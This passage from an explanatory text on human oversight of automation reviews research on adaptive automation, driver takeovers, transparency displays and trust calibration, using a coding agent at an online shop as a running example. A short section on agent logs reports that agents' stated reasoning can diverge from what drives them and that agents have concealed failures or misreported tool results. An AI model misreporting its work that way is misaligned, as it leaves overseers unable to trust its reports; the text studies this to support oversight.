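| A model of the person | The model predicts poor attention after 40 approvals, and the agent leaves the next change to the engineer | Different people get the same treatment |

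A trigger can move work away from someone who has too much or return it to someone who has too little.

### Giving work back and taking it away

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether giving work back to people reduces complacency. Participants did the same kind of flight tasks as in the 1993 complacency experiment, in three half-hour sessions, while automation handled the engine readings. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been catching too few of the automation's failures did the task by hand, and the control groups never did.

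All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the automation resumed, both groups with a manual period caught significantly more. People lose or regain little skill in so short a time, so the manual work probably helped by drawing their attention back to the engines rather than by maintaining their skill. The experiment ended 40 minutes after the manual period, so it didn't test whether the improvement would last until the next day.

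Both the fixed schedule and measuring each person first improved monitoring. The shop could therefore skip the measurement and have its engineer review an occasional change without the agent's summary or the highlighting tool.

The evidence for taking work away from people at the right moment is weaker than it looks. In a 2009 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had 16 people supervise a simulated drone and a ground robot, answer radio messages and watch a map for changes. Halfway through some of the five-minute missions, software took over identifying the drone's targets. It always did so in the static condition, but in the adaptive condition it did so only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the map changes so far.

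| Condition | Map changes noticed in the second half | Workload rating, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | 22.6% | 42.5 |
| Static | 42.9% | 32.5 |
| Adaptive | 57.8% | 23.8 |

But almost everyone fell below the threshold, so the software came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same point as in the static ones. People in the two conditions received nearly identical help, so matching the help to each person's needs can hardly explain a gap of 15 percentage points. The safer conclusion is that some help at a busy time was much better than none.

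The level of automation and its timing seem to affect different things. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, varied the level of automation in a control task and switched it on for 20, 40 or 60% of the time. The level mainly affected situation awareness and task performance. Low levels gave the best performance, while intermediate levels gave better situation awareness without improving performance or reducing workload. Timing mainly affected workload and performance on a second task, monitoring, which people did better when the automation ran for longer.

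The level of automation and the timing that worked best individually were not the best combination, so a designer who tests the two separately could choose a poor pair.

### Who should decide?

An adaptive system spares people a decision when they are busiest, but it can surprise them. The engineer might think the agent is still holding its changes for approval when it has already begun to release them. With an adaptable system, the engineer knows about the switch because they made it. But as Vogl and colleagues point out, choosing a setting is one more task for a pilot who is already overloaded.

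In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues had students do several flight tasks at once. In one experiment, electrodes on the scalp measured how engaged each student was, and the system switched a steering task between manual and automatic accordingly. In the other, students could press a button to automate the steering for ten seconds. The only significant difference between the experiments was that students with the button reported a higher workload.

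Each experiment also included people who received someone else's sequence of switches and had no control over it. In the button experiment, people who controlled the switching managed their simulated resources worse than those who did not. Both groups had the same amount of automation, so those in control presumably did worse because they had to decide when to use it.

However, a button that gives only ten seconds of help has to be pressed repeatedly, which few real products would require. The brain-based system also didn't improve performance compared with receiving the same switches from someone else. The results are stronger evidence against that button than for reading people's brain activity.

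Other experiments support letting the person choose. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, describes work by Sauer and colleagues in which people under high stress used more active strategies and felt more confident when they set the automation themselves. When a system stepped in because performance had dropped, people were sometimes more tired and anxious, perhaps because the intervention felt like a reprimand.

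Johnson also pooled 35 studies and found that triggers based on performance brought the smallest and least consistent benefits, while triggers based on the person's state brought the largest. But some of the studies compared flexible automation with static automation and others with none, and some let the user do the switching, so we can't tell from the averages who should decide when to switch.

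One compromise is for the system to choose when to offer a change and for the person to decide whether to accept it. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025), Vogl, Atchley and colleagues had 24 US Army aviators perform simulated flight tasks with automation that responded to a model of their workload. Handoffs were voluntary in two of the four sessions and forced by the system in the other two. With voluntary handoffs, the aviators understood their situation much better and were better at adjusting how much they relied on the automation.

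People may have kept track of what was going on because agreeing to a handoff takes a moment's attention. If handoff offers came dozens of times an afternoon, though, approval fatigue could remove that benefit.

### Delegation by plays

Someone who can only accept or refuse an offer still depends on what the system proposes. In 2007 Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman described a fuller kind of delegation, modelled on team sports. A quarterback calls a play by name, and the other players know the plan well enough to work out their own parts during the play. A person and an automated system can likewise share a set of named plans. The person calls one and either leaves the details to the system or constrains them, for example by requiring a step or ruling out an action.

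The shop could write a play called "repair a payment fault":

1. Reproduce the fault on the bank's test system.
2. Write a change that removes it.
3. Simulate a lost reply and count the charges.
4. Stop and report to the engineer.

An engineer in a hurry can call the play as it stands. With more time, they might add that every attempt at a payment must carry the same key, or that the agent must not change the refund code. Most of the thinking happens when someone writes the play, so the engineer keeps control without much extra work in an emergency.

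In experiments that Parasuraman, Miller and others published in 2005, people directed teams of simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. They did better when they could both call plays and steer robots by hand than when they could use only one method. But a game with fixed rules suits plays well. Like written procedures, plays cover only what the people who wrote them foresaw, and the agent fills in the rest. Calling a play does not prevent the double charges if nobody has thought to limit the choice of key. After the first incident, the shop can add the limit to the play permanently.

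### Taking back the wheel

Whoever starts the change, someone has to take over work that was going on without them. Partly automated cars have made this a common problem. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any time.

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants. It found no overall difference in workload between supervising the car and driving it (0.04 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.15). But drivers looked away from the road more when the automation was on, by about half a standard deviation.

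Drivers using the automation also took up more side tasks, such as texting, but this result came mostly from three simulator samples. On real roads the increase was small and not significant. Some of the studies found that drivers with experience of the automation took up more side tasks, so a first drive may make the automation look safer than it is.

Workload falls when the driver no longer has to watch the road. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) reviewed earlier studies of cars that drive themselves until they ask for help. Drivers rated their workload at 43.5% of the maximum when driving by hand and 22.7% with this automation. Their situation awareness could improve if they had a reason to look for hazards, but it got worse if they did something else. The automation that reduces workload the most therefore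 also lets drivers lose the most awareness of the road before they have to take over.

The time people need to take over varies widely. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers who faced no emergency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control after the car prompted them. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 60 metres in the shorter time and nearly 800 metres in the longer. Because the range is so wide, an average would be a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give.

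A person can take over quickly and still do it badly. Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Drivers with the shorter warning reacted sooner, but their reactions were generally worse. A driver can grab the wheel by reflex but has to look in the mirror to find out whether the next lane is free. The co-pilot of Air France 447 took the controls almost at once, then raised the nose without understanding what the aircraft was doing. Researchers who record only when a person's hands reach the controls would count both the drivers' fast reactions and the co-pilot's as successes.

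Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, argues that the drawbacks of handovers make repeated switching a problematic long-term strategy, and favours splitting a task so that the person always keeps part of it. Twelve pilots in a simulator responded faster to warning lights and gauges when automation found the targets but left the firing to them than when it did both. The group was small, but the result suggests that keeping one decision need not distract people from their other work. The shop could likewise always leave the choice of payment key to its engineer and let the agent write the code around it.

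### Letting a coding agent run

People who use coding agents may change the division of work several times a day. They can approve each step, approve a plan and leave the agent to carry it out, or let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong. This is adaptable automation, because the user picks the setting.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for its coding agent, Claude Code. A turn here is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.

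| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns the user interrupted | About 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users thus gave the agent more freedom but also stopped it more often. They may have moved from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when needed, which is closer to supervisory control. Part of the rise in interruptions follows almost automatically from switching approvals off, because users who no longer approve each step can't refuse one and have to interrupt instead. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder jobs. An interruption rate doesn't measure whether people stopped the agent at the right moments.

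Later in 2026, Anthropic made automatic command checking the default, so a session with few permission requests no longer shows that the user chose to work that way. This arrangement is partly adaptive, because software now determines which commands can go ahead.

The agent can also start a handover. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. The engineer is then like a driver whose car has asked for help, except that an unfinished code change can wait. The agent can stop between edits instead of halfway through one, so that the engineer doesn't inherit code that no longer runs.

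A fault in the live service at two in the morning needs prompt attention, and the engineer could type a first command within seconds of the alarm. If they haven't understood the fault, that command might restart the service and send a new batch of duplicate charges. Switching off automatic retries first would give them more time to understand it, much as a longer warning gives a driver more time to understand the situation on the road. The shop's rehearsals should measure how long the engineer takes to explain why customers are paying twice, as well as how soon they type the first command.

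## Transparency: what the system should show

In human-factors research, transparency is the degree to which a system shows its operator what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. For example, an engineer investigating double charges could explain them sooner if the coding agent's screen showed what the agent had changed and why.

In some other fields, "transparency" means nearly the opposite. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) explain in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* that people who design remote-controlled robots call a system transparent when its operator can forget it is there. The paper calls this "seeing-through" transparency and the human-factors kind "seeing-into". Hiding automation is much easier to defend when nobody will ever have to correct it. A car's electronic stability control works invisibly, and drivers would gain little from watching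 it correct a skid. Boeing took the same approach to the nose-lowering software on the 737 MAX, which pilots might have to correct. It had considered a light to tell pilots that the software had failed, but merged it with the warning for a related system.

### State, reasons, projection and uncertainty

The best-known model of what a system should show comes from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), by Chen, Procci and colleagues, who worked for or with the US Army Research Laboratory. The model's three levels are based on Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The table gives examples of what the coding agent might have shown before the engineer approved its change.

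| Level | What the display shows | Awareness it supports | Example at the online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | State: what the system is doing, its goals and what it proposes | Perception | The agent is adding a second attempt for when the bank doesn't answer |
| 2 | Reasons: why it chose this, and the limits it took into account | Comprehension | Most failed payments come from slow replies, and the bank might refuse a key it has already seen |
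| 3 | Projection and uncertainty: what it expects, and how sure it is | Projection | Fewer payments should fail, but the agent hasn't checked what happens if a reply gets lost |

Uncertainty and projection belong to the same level, but an agent can show one without the other. Showing only the forecast of fewer failed payments would have made the change look safer. Seeing the note about lost replies might have led someone to stop the change.

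The match with situation awareness is also looser than it looks in the table. Endsley's levels describe what a person knows about the whole situation, whereas Chen and colleagues' levels describe what a display shows about one system. Someone could take in everything on the agent's screen and still not know that the bank lost several replies last week. Endsley's levels also build on each other, but Chen and colleagues say that an operator may not need all of theirs. In an emergency, it may be enough to show the proposed action and its expected result, for example that switching off automatic retries will stop the double charges. This is plausible, but nobody had tested it when *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed the research.

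Explaining how a model works internally is a different task. AI researchers either build models simple enough for people to read or explain a complex model afterwards, for example by measuring which inputs most affected its output. Skraaning and colleagues note that these methods originally served the developers of AI systems rather than their users. The engineer could learn which words in a request most influenced the agent and still not know that it gives each payment attempt a new key.

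A general account of what a system considers may still help if people get it before they start. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* by Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), students steered a simulated ship with an aid that advised which way to turn. Researchers told them beforehand that it weighed safety, efficiency and the rules of navigation. They followed its advice more than participants in an earlier experiment had, and performed better. However, the earlier aid did not account for the navigation rules, so some of the improvement may have come from more sensible advice rather than the explanation.

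### Directing several unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested displays based on the three levels. Participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle through 24 missions. For each mission, an agent recommended a plan and offered a backup. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or what the commander wanted.

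Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest showed only the plans. Another added the agent's reasons, in a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic that compared factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest also showed the agent's uncertainty, such as about how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Bhaskara gives the rates for the two fuller displays and their improvement over the simplest, so the simplest display's rates can be calculated.

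| Display | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Showing the system's reasons made people better at both accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones. Adding information about uncertainty made them better still at rejecting bad plans, but did not significantly change how often they accepted good ones. Response time and workload did not differ significantly between the three displays, so these benefits apparently took no extra time or effort.

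Since five in eight recommendations were correct, these rates imply that people chose the right plan about 68% of the time with the simplest display, 80% when it also showed reasons, and 86% when it showed uncertainty as well. Accepting every recommendation would have been right 62.5% of the time, so people who saw only the plans did little better than the agent could have done alone.

People also have good reason to study an agent's display when the agent is wrong three times in eight. The coding agent at the shop is wrong far less often, so its engineer has less reason to study its display and also has other things to do.

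### When more information did not help

Other experiments found less consistent benefits. In a study by Wright and colleagues that Bhaskara reviews, an agent recommended route changes to someone guiding a convoy. When the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations. When it also said how old the report was, such as one hour, the improvement disappeared.

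Wright and colleagues thought that showing the age of a report created ambiguity. This seems more likely than Bhaskara's explanation, that too much information can overwhelm people, because the age adds only a few words, and someone who learns that the fog was there an hour ago still has to guess whether it has cleared. The coding agent could create the same ambiguity by mentioning that the bank's instructions date from last year without checking whether they have changed.

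Selkowitz and colleagues paused a simulation to ask people about a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. People understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its situation better when the display added expected outcomes to the robot's reasons. When the display also showed uncertainty, their scores were no longer significantly better than with the simpler displays. But their scores were not significantly worse than when only uncertainty was left out, so this is weak evidence that showing it did harm.

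These experiments are hard to compare by level because, after reasons, one added uncertainty, another expected outcomes and a third the age of a report. Skraaning and colleagues object that researchers have put the same content at different levels of the model, sometimes within a single display, and conclude that the model is not yet validated. Designers can learn more from these studies by asking which piece of information helped with which decision.

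*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments and grouped them by the person's job. Transparency tended to help people who had to accept or reject a system's proposals and those who supervised a system and could step in. There was no clear pattern for people who only watched, partly because few of those studies measured performance. Only two experiments found that transparency increased workload, and in one of them the researchers blamed the extra text people had to read.

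Twelve of the studies used students or other non-experts, and some were very small. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) is the clearest exception. It reports three simulator experiments with licensed nuclear operators. In the first two, displays showed the automation's activity next to the valves, pumps and other equipment it controlled, and operators also had separate displays and spoken messages about that activity. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators responded faster to disturbances, noticed more deviations, achieved more of their goals and found the work less demanding.

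Participants rated their awareness higher only in the second experiment, and only when the spoken messages included the cause of a failure as well as the name of the failed equipment. These ratings may measure confidence more than awareness, so the performance results are more convincing.

In the third experiment, an automated agent started up the whole plant from cold while the operators monitored it. Extra screens listed the agent's current step, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts. With these screens, operators achieved no more of their goals, and their awareness and workload did not change. They noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked less of its information. The reviewers suggest that operators could not follow both the plant and the agent, and that the separate screens drew their attention away from the plant.

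The type of automation changed along with the layout, so the experiment cannot show which change was responsible. Skraaning and Jamieson advise against assuming that what worked for individual components will work for agents. Their advice matters for the shop because a panel showing a coding agent's activity beside the code is much closer to the third experiment than to the first two.

Letting operators choose how much information they see may not help them use automation more accurately. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that operators with this choice were no more accurate in using automation than those with a fixed display.

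### Does a transparent display keep people in the loop?

The case for transparency as an answer to Bainbridge is simple:

1. The display shows what the system is doing, why, and what it expects.
2. The operator therefore knows these things.
3. Someone who knows these things can tell when to step in.

The display gives the operator this knowledge only if it is accurate and the operator reads it. To step in at the right time, the operator must also be able to judge what they read.

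A display can represent the system's own processing correctly and still be wrong about the world. Suppose the 737 MAX had shown its pilots that software was lowering the nose because the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The display would have been right about the software but wrong about the aircraft, because the sensor was faulty. The pilots would still have known that software was pushing the nose down. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, so the results are of little use for judging displays that contain errors.

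*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment whose displays contained errors. For each of 200 missions, 131 students had up to 25 seconds to choose between two unmanned vehicles, with advice from an automated aid that was correct 75% of the time. The fuller display showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had considered. If the aid had overlooked rain on a route, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the aid's graph, so students could find the mistake by comparing the two.

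With the fuller display, students accepted correct advice more often, decided faster and reported less workload. They became more inclined to agree with the aid, but were no better at rejecting wrong advice, even though the display now showed the evidence against it. In another experiment with a similar task, more transparency made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

One likely reason is that people do not read the display closely when they expect the system to be right. In an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants knew in advance how reliable the aid would be. The fuller display helped them reject wrong advice from a less reliable aid but not from a more reliable one. The same inattention underlies complacency, and it would make transparency least effective with the most reliable systems.

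Confidence ratings, which might help people decide when to look closely, did not improve overall accuracy in the 2024 experiment. Some students also saw whether the aid was "highly" confident in its advice, meaning 90% likely to be correct, or only "somewhat" confident, meaning 60%. When confidence was low, they rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice. The rating did not make the fuller display more useful either. With two vehicles to choose from, following advice that is right 60% of the time is still better than choosing the other vehicle, so a low rating helps only if people respond by checking. Pharmer and colleagues likewise found no benefit from confidence ratings in their ship experiment.

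Even an accurate display is of little use to someone who reads it carefully but can't judge it. The students could check the aid because the map contained everything they needed. The shop's engineer might read that the agent creates a new key for each attempt because the bank could refuse an old one, which sounds sensible to someone who has forgotten what the keys are for. Transparency therefore depends on the knowledge that automation may erode, and it can't replace practice.

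Pooled results still favour transparency. Pharmer and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved the accuracy of people working with automation and moderately improved their speed. It also improved their awareness and made them depend more on the automation. More dependence improves results when the advice is usually right, but it doesn't help an engineer find the rare change that is wrong.

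### What an agent's log leaves out

Coding agents already display a great deal. An agent may produce plans, commands, test results, messages to other agents and a running commentary on its reasoning as it works. This material arrives faster than anyone can read it and, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, is scattered across components that can change or disappear. An engineer may have thousands of lines to read and still be unable to find out why the agent chose one tool over another.

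The commentary may also be false. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which a model's stated reasoning did not reflect what drove its actions, and other work in which agents' reports concealed failures. An agent can also misreport what a tool returned. The shop's software should therefore copy the test results directly to the engineer's screen instead of relying on the agent's summary.

How much a false reason matters depends on what the engineer uses it for. Suppose the agent writes that it created a new key because the bank's instructions require one, when it was actually imitating code from another part of the shop. The engineer can check the instructions and find that they require the opposite. If they had required a new key, the change would have been sound whatever the agent's actual reason. But an engineer who believed the stated reason would also expect the agent to follow the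 bank's instructions next time, and checking this change would not correct that expectation.

Plans seem to be an alternative to reading a long log, since they are short and arrive before the work is done. Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026) found that experienced developers trust an agent's plan as a guide to what it will do. According to Mitchell and colleagues, these developers also assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They could become so distant from the code they had to review that they struggled to find and fix even simple problems.

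Relying on the plan saves time and may be reasonable when agents rarely depart from their plans. But an agent makes its plan before it has met any difficulties. If a test fails halfway through, the agent may change its approach, and an engineer who approved the plan may not notice. Software could compare the files the agent changed with those named in the plan and mark any differences. It would not catch the problem with the payment key unless the plan stated which key each attempt would carry.

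Samir Passi, who co-wrote the paper with Mitchell, has argued separately that the way agents now provide transparency is incompatible with effective oversight. Drawing on this argument, Mitchell and colleagues write that agents present their processing on their own terms, whereas design should start from what the person needs to understand. On this view, a longer or better organised log would not solve the problem, because it would still describe the agent's steps and leave the engineer to work out what those steps mean for customers.

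The third nuclear experiment supports this criticism, because screens full of accurate information about an agent drew operators' attention away from the plant. The unmanned vehicle experiments suggest that transparency does not always cause this problem. Their displays were organised around one decision and helped people make it, though more reliably when the advice was good.

Complete logs are useful even if nobody can follow them live. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish comprehensibility, which operators need while they work, from traceability, which lets others work out later why something failed. The shop could keep the full log for investigating failures and give its engineer a much shorter page before approval. That page might show which key a repeated payment carries, and how many times the customer paid in a test where the bank's reply got lost.

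## Calibrated trust and appropriate reliance

Even with the right facts on the page, the engineer must decide whether to accept the coding agent's change, usually without time to verify everything. That decision depends partly on trust, which Lee and See define in *Trust in automation* (2004) as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as approving the change.

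Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An engineer who distrusts the agent may still approve its code because a sale starts at noon, and one who trusts it may write a small fix by hand because describing the fix would take longer. Questionnaires about trust are therefore a weak guide to what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. In *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that linked a language model's claims to evidence lowered 26 participants' trust in the model but did not significantly change how much they relied on it.

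In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse (relying on automation too much) from disuse (relying on it too little). Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Misuse is broader than complacency, because someone can check automated advice carefully and still be wrong to follow it.

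### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Suppose the online shop has an automatic checker that labels each of the agent's changes safe or unsafe, and 90% of its labels are right. An engineer who expects 99% of the labels to be right overtrusts the checker, and one who expects 70% distrusts it.

Lee and See use "resolution" for how much trust changes when capability changes. An engineer who trusts a checker that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 97% of the time has poor resolution. Lee and See use "specificity" for whether trust applies to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. If a checker is less reliable on payments code than on page layouts, the engineer needs specificity to trust it differently on each and resolution to make that difference large enough.

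A general inclination to trust machines is different from overtrust. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency caught 53% of an automated system's failures, while low scorers caught 19%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but say this needs more research.

### When to follow the advice

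Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should follow advice when it is more likely to be right than their own judgement, given the available cues. Suppose the shop's engineer judges 80% of changes correctly, whatever code they affect. The checker is right on 60% of changes to payments code and 97.5% of the rest. Payments changes make up a fifth of the total and are easy to recognise.

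| Who decides | Payments changes (20%) | Other changes (80%) | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Checker | 60% | 97.5% | 90% |
| Engineer on payments, checker on the rest | 80% | 97.5% | 94% |

An engineer who knows only the averages will always follow the checker, because it is right 90% of the time and the engineer only 80%. Their trust is perfectly calibrated to the checker's overall record, yet they make 10 mistakes in every 100 changes instead of 6.

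The rule compares the advice with the person's own judgement, so low reliability alone does not justify ignoring the advice. If the engineer also found payments code hard, and judged only 55% of those changes correctly, they should still follow the checker there. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists this kind of error, misjudging how well the automated or manual method would work, as a cause of both misuse and disuse. The engineer's own confidence is also a cue. If they remember the last time the bank lost a reply, they may be almost certain about one change and have no idea about the next.

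The gain depends on recognising which cases fall in the checker's weak spot. Suppose the weak spot were harder to see, and the engineer noticed only half of the cases in it while wrongly suspecting a tenth of the others. Overruling the checker would gain 2 percentage points on the cases they noticed and lose 1.4 on their false suspicions, bringing the total to 90.6%, which is hardly better than always following the checker.

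### Why agreement rates mislead

The simplest measure of reliance is how often people agree with the AI. In the example, an engineer who follows the checker except on payments code will agree with it on about 91% of changes, assuming the two make independent mistakes on payments code. An engineer who reverses 9% of its labels at random will also agree with it on about 91% of changes, but will be right on only 83%, compared with 94% for the first engineer.

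Researchers get further by asking people for an answer before showing them the advice. They can then look only at the disagreements that matter, using two measures whose formulas appear in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023):

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

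Suppose an engineer starts out wrong 40 times when the checker is right, and switches 36 times (90%). They start out right 10 times when the checker is wrong, and keep their answer 3 times (30%) and switch 7 times. Their overall switch rate is 43 out of 50, or 86%, which doesn't show how rarely they resist bad advice. Someone who switched in 86% of disagreements, whether the advice was good or bad, would score 86% and 14%, which add up to 100%. This engineer's scores add up to 120%, so they can tell good advice from bad to some extent.

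Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately. Ten measured relative AI reliance, and nine measured relative self-reliance. In 20 studies, participants had to answer before seeing advice in at least some of the experiments, and 20 studies used participants without expertise in the task. Requiring an answer first makes the results harder to apply to code review, because engineers seldom write their own version before reading the agent's, and having to answer first may itself change how people treat advice.

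### Confidence scores and explanations

If the checker showed a confidence score for each label, the engineer could see its weak spots without having to learn them. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations add anything to such a score. About 100 people in each version of the experiment judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the US law-school admission test. They received advice, with a confidence score, from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some versions also included an explanation, for example by highlighting the words that had most influenced the advice.

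Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the score alone and 88% when the AI also explained its choice. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct, so losses when it was wrong offset gains when it was right. The partial exception was book reviews, where explaining the AI's choice helped people when it was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were easy for a person to see.

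Every version with advice included a confidence score, so the experiment does not show how much the score helped. The scores were also more reliable than those many systems would provide. The AI's raw scores for the reviews did not match how often it was right, so Bansal and colleagues corrected them using examples with known answers. A coding agent's stated confidence of 95% may not have been corrected in this way.

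Doubting an AI's advice improves accuracy only if the person has a better answer. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining both possible answers when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less in those cases, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Making people answer first

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had 199 people look at pictures of meals, pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation. In the three forcing versions, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

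| Picking the ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people who were forced to think were more than three times as likely to answer correctly as other AI users, although they still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, however. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the figures imply that accuracy on the rest fell from roughly 72% to 67%. The forcing designs seem to have made people rely on the AI less in general, even when it was right.

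The percentages pool all three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from each other. The experiment is therefore evidence for slowing people down in some way, but only weak evidence for specifically making them answer first.

### What changed with language models

Language models give advice in fluent paragraphs, often with reasons the user didn't request. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered eight hard yes-or-no or either-or questions with a model's help. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two, and the 90% column assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate model.

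| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct, model right 50% of the time | Correct, model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Much as in Bansal and colleagues' study, the explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. But the sources were real and mostly accurate, and 189 of the 308 people never opened one. An invented or irrelevant source might make a wrong answer more convincing.

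The best display also depends on the model's accuracy. Sources alone do best when the model is right half the time, but explanations become more valuable when it is right 90% of the time, because accepting right answers then matters more than catching the few wrong ones. At that higher accuracy, people using any of the displays would also score well below the 90% they could reach by accepting every answer, which is disuse. The participants could not know how accurate the model was, and most people get these questions wrong.

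The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also found that explanations encourage people to accept an AI's advice more than they help people judge it. Adding explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People corrected the AI's wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

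Showing uncertainty in a language model's answer has not worked much better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer difficult medical questions with a model that was right on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw it for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Colouring uncertain words made people agree with the model more. Showing uncertainty for each step made them less likely to search the web or open links, as if they took the display as a substitute for checking.

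The colours reflect how likely the model was to choose each word, which may be part of the trouble, because a likely word can still appear in a false statement. If the coding agent writes that each attempt "needs a new key", every word could look certain even if no new key is needed.

### Does answering first still help?

The evidence from language models is less direct. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), about 400 people answered two law-school admission questions and two questions about how many beans were in a jar. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The table covers the law-school questions on which the advice differed from a person's first answer. Keeping the first answer when the advice was wrong counts as resisting wrong advice, even if that answer was also wrong.

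| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% | 110% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 56% | 127% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 114% |
| With the answer left for the reader to work out | 58% | 63% | 121% |

People who saw ordinary advice after committing to an answer still abandoned their answer for wrong advice 56% of the time. Committing first therefore does not prevent misuse. The experiment can't show whether it reduces misuse, because everyone committed to an answer before seeing the advice.

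Highlighting and withholding the answer made people resist wrong advice significantly more often, though they also seemed to follow right advice less, much as in the meal experiment. Only the one-sentence reminder significantly improved the balance between resisting wrong advice and following right advice (p = .04). The reminder would be very easy to add, but it did not significantly improve the balance when people estimated the beans, and its effect may not last, because people who see the same warning on every answer will probably stop reading it.

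### Learning whom to trust

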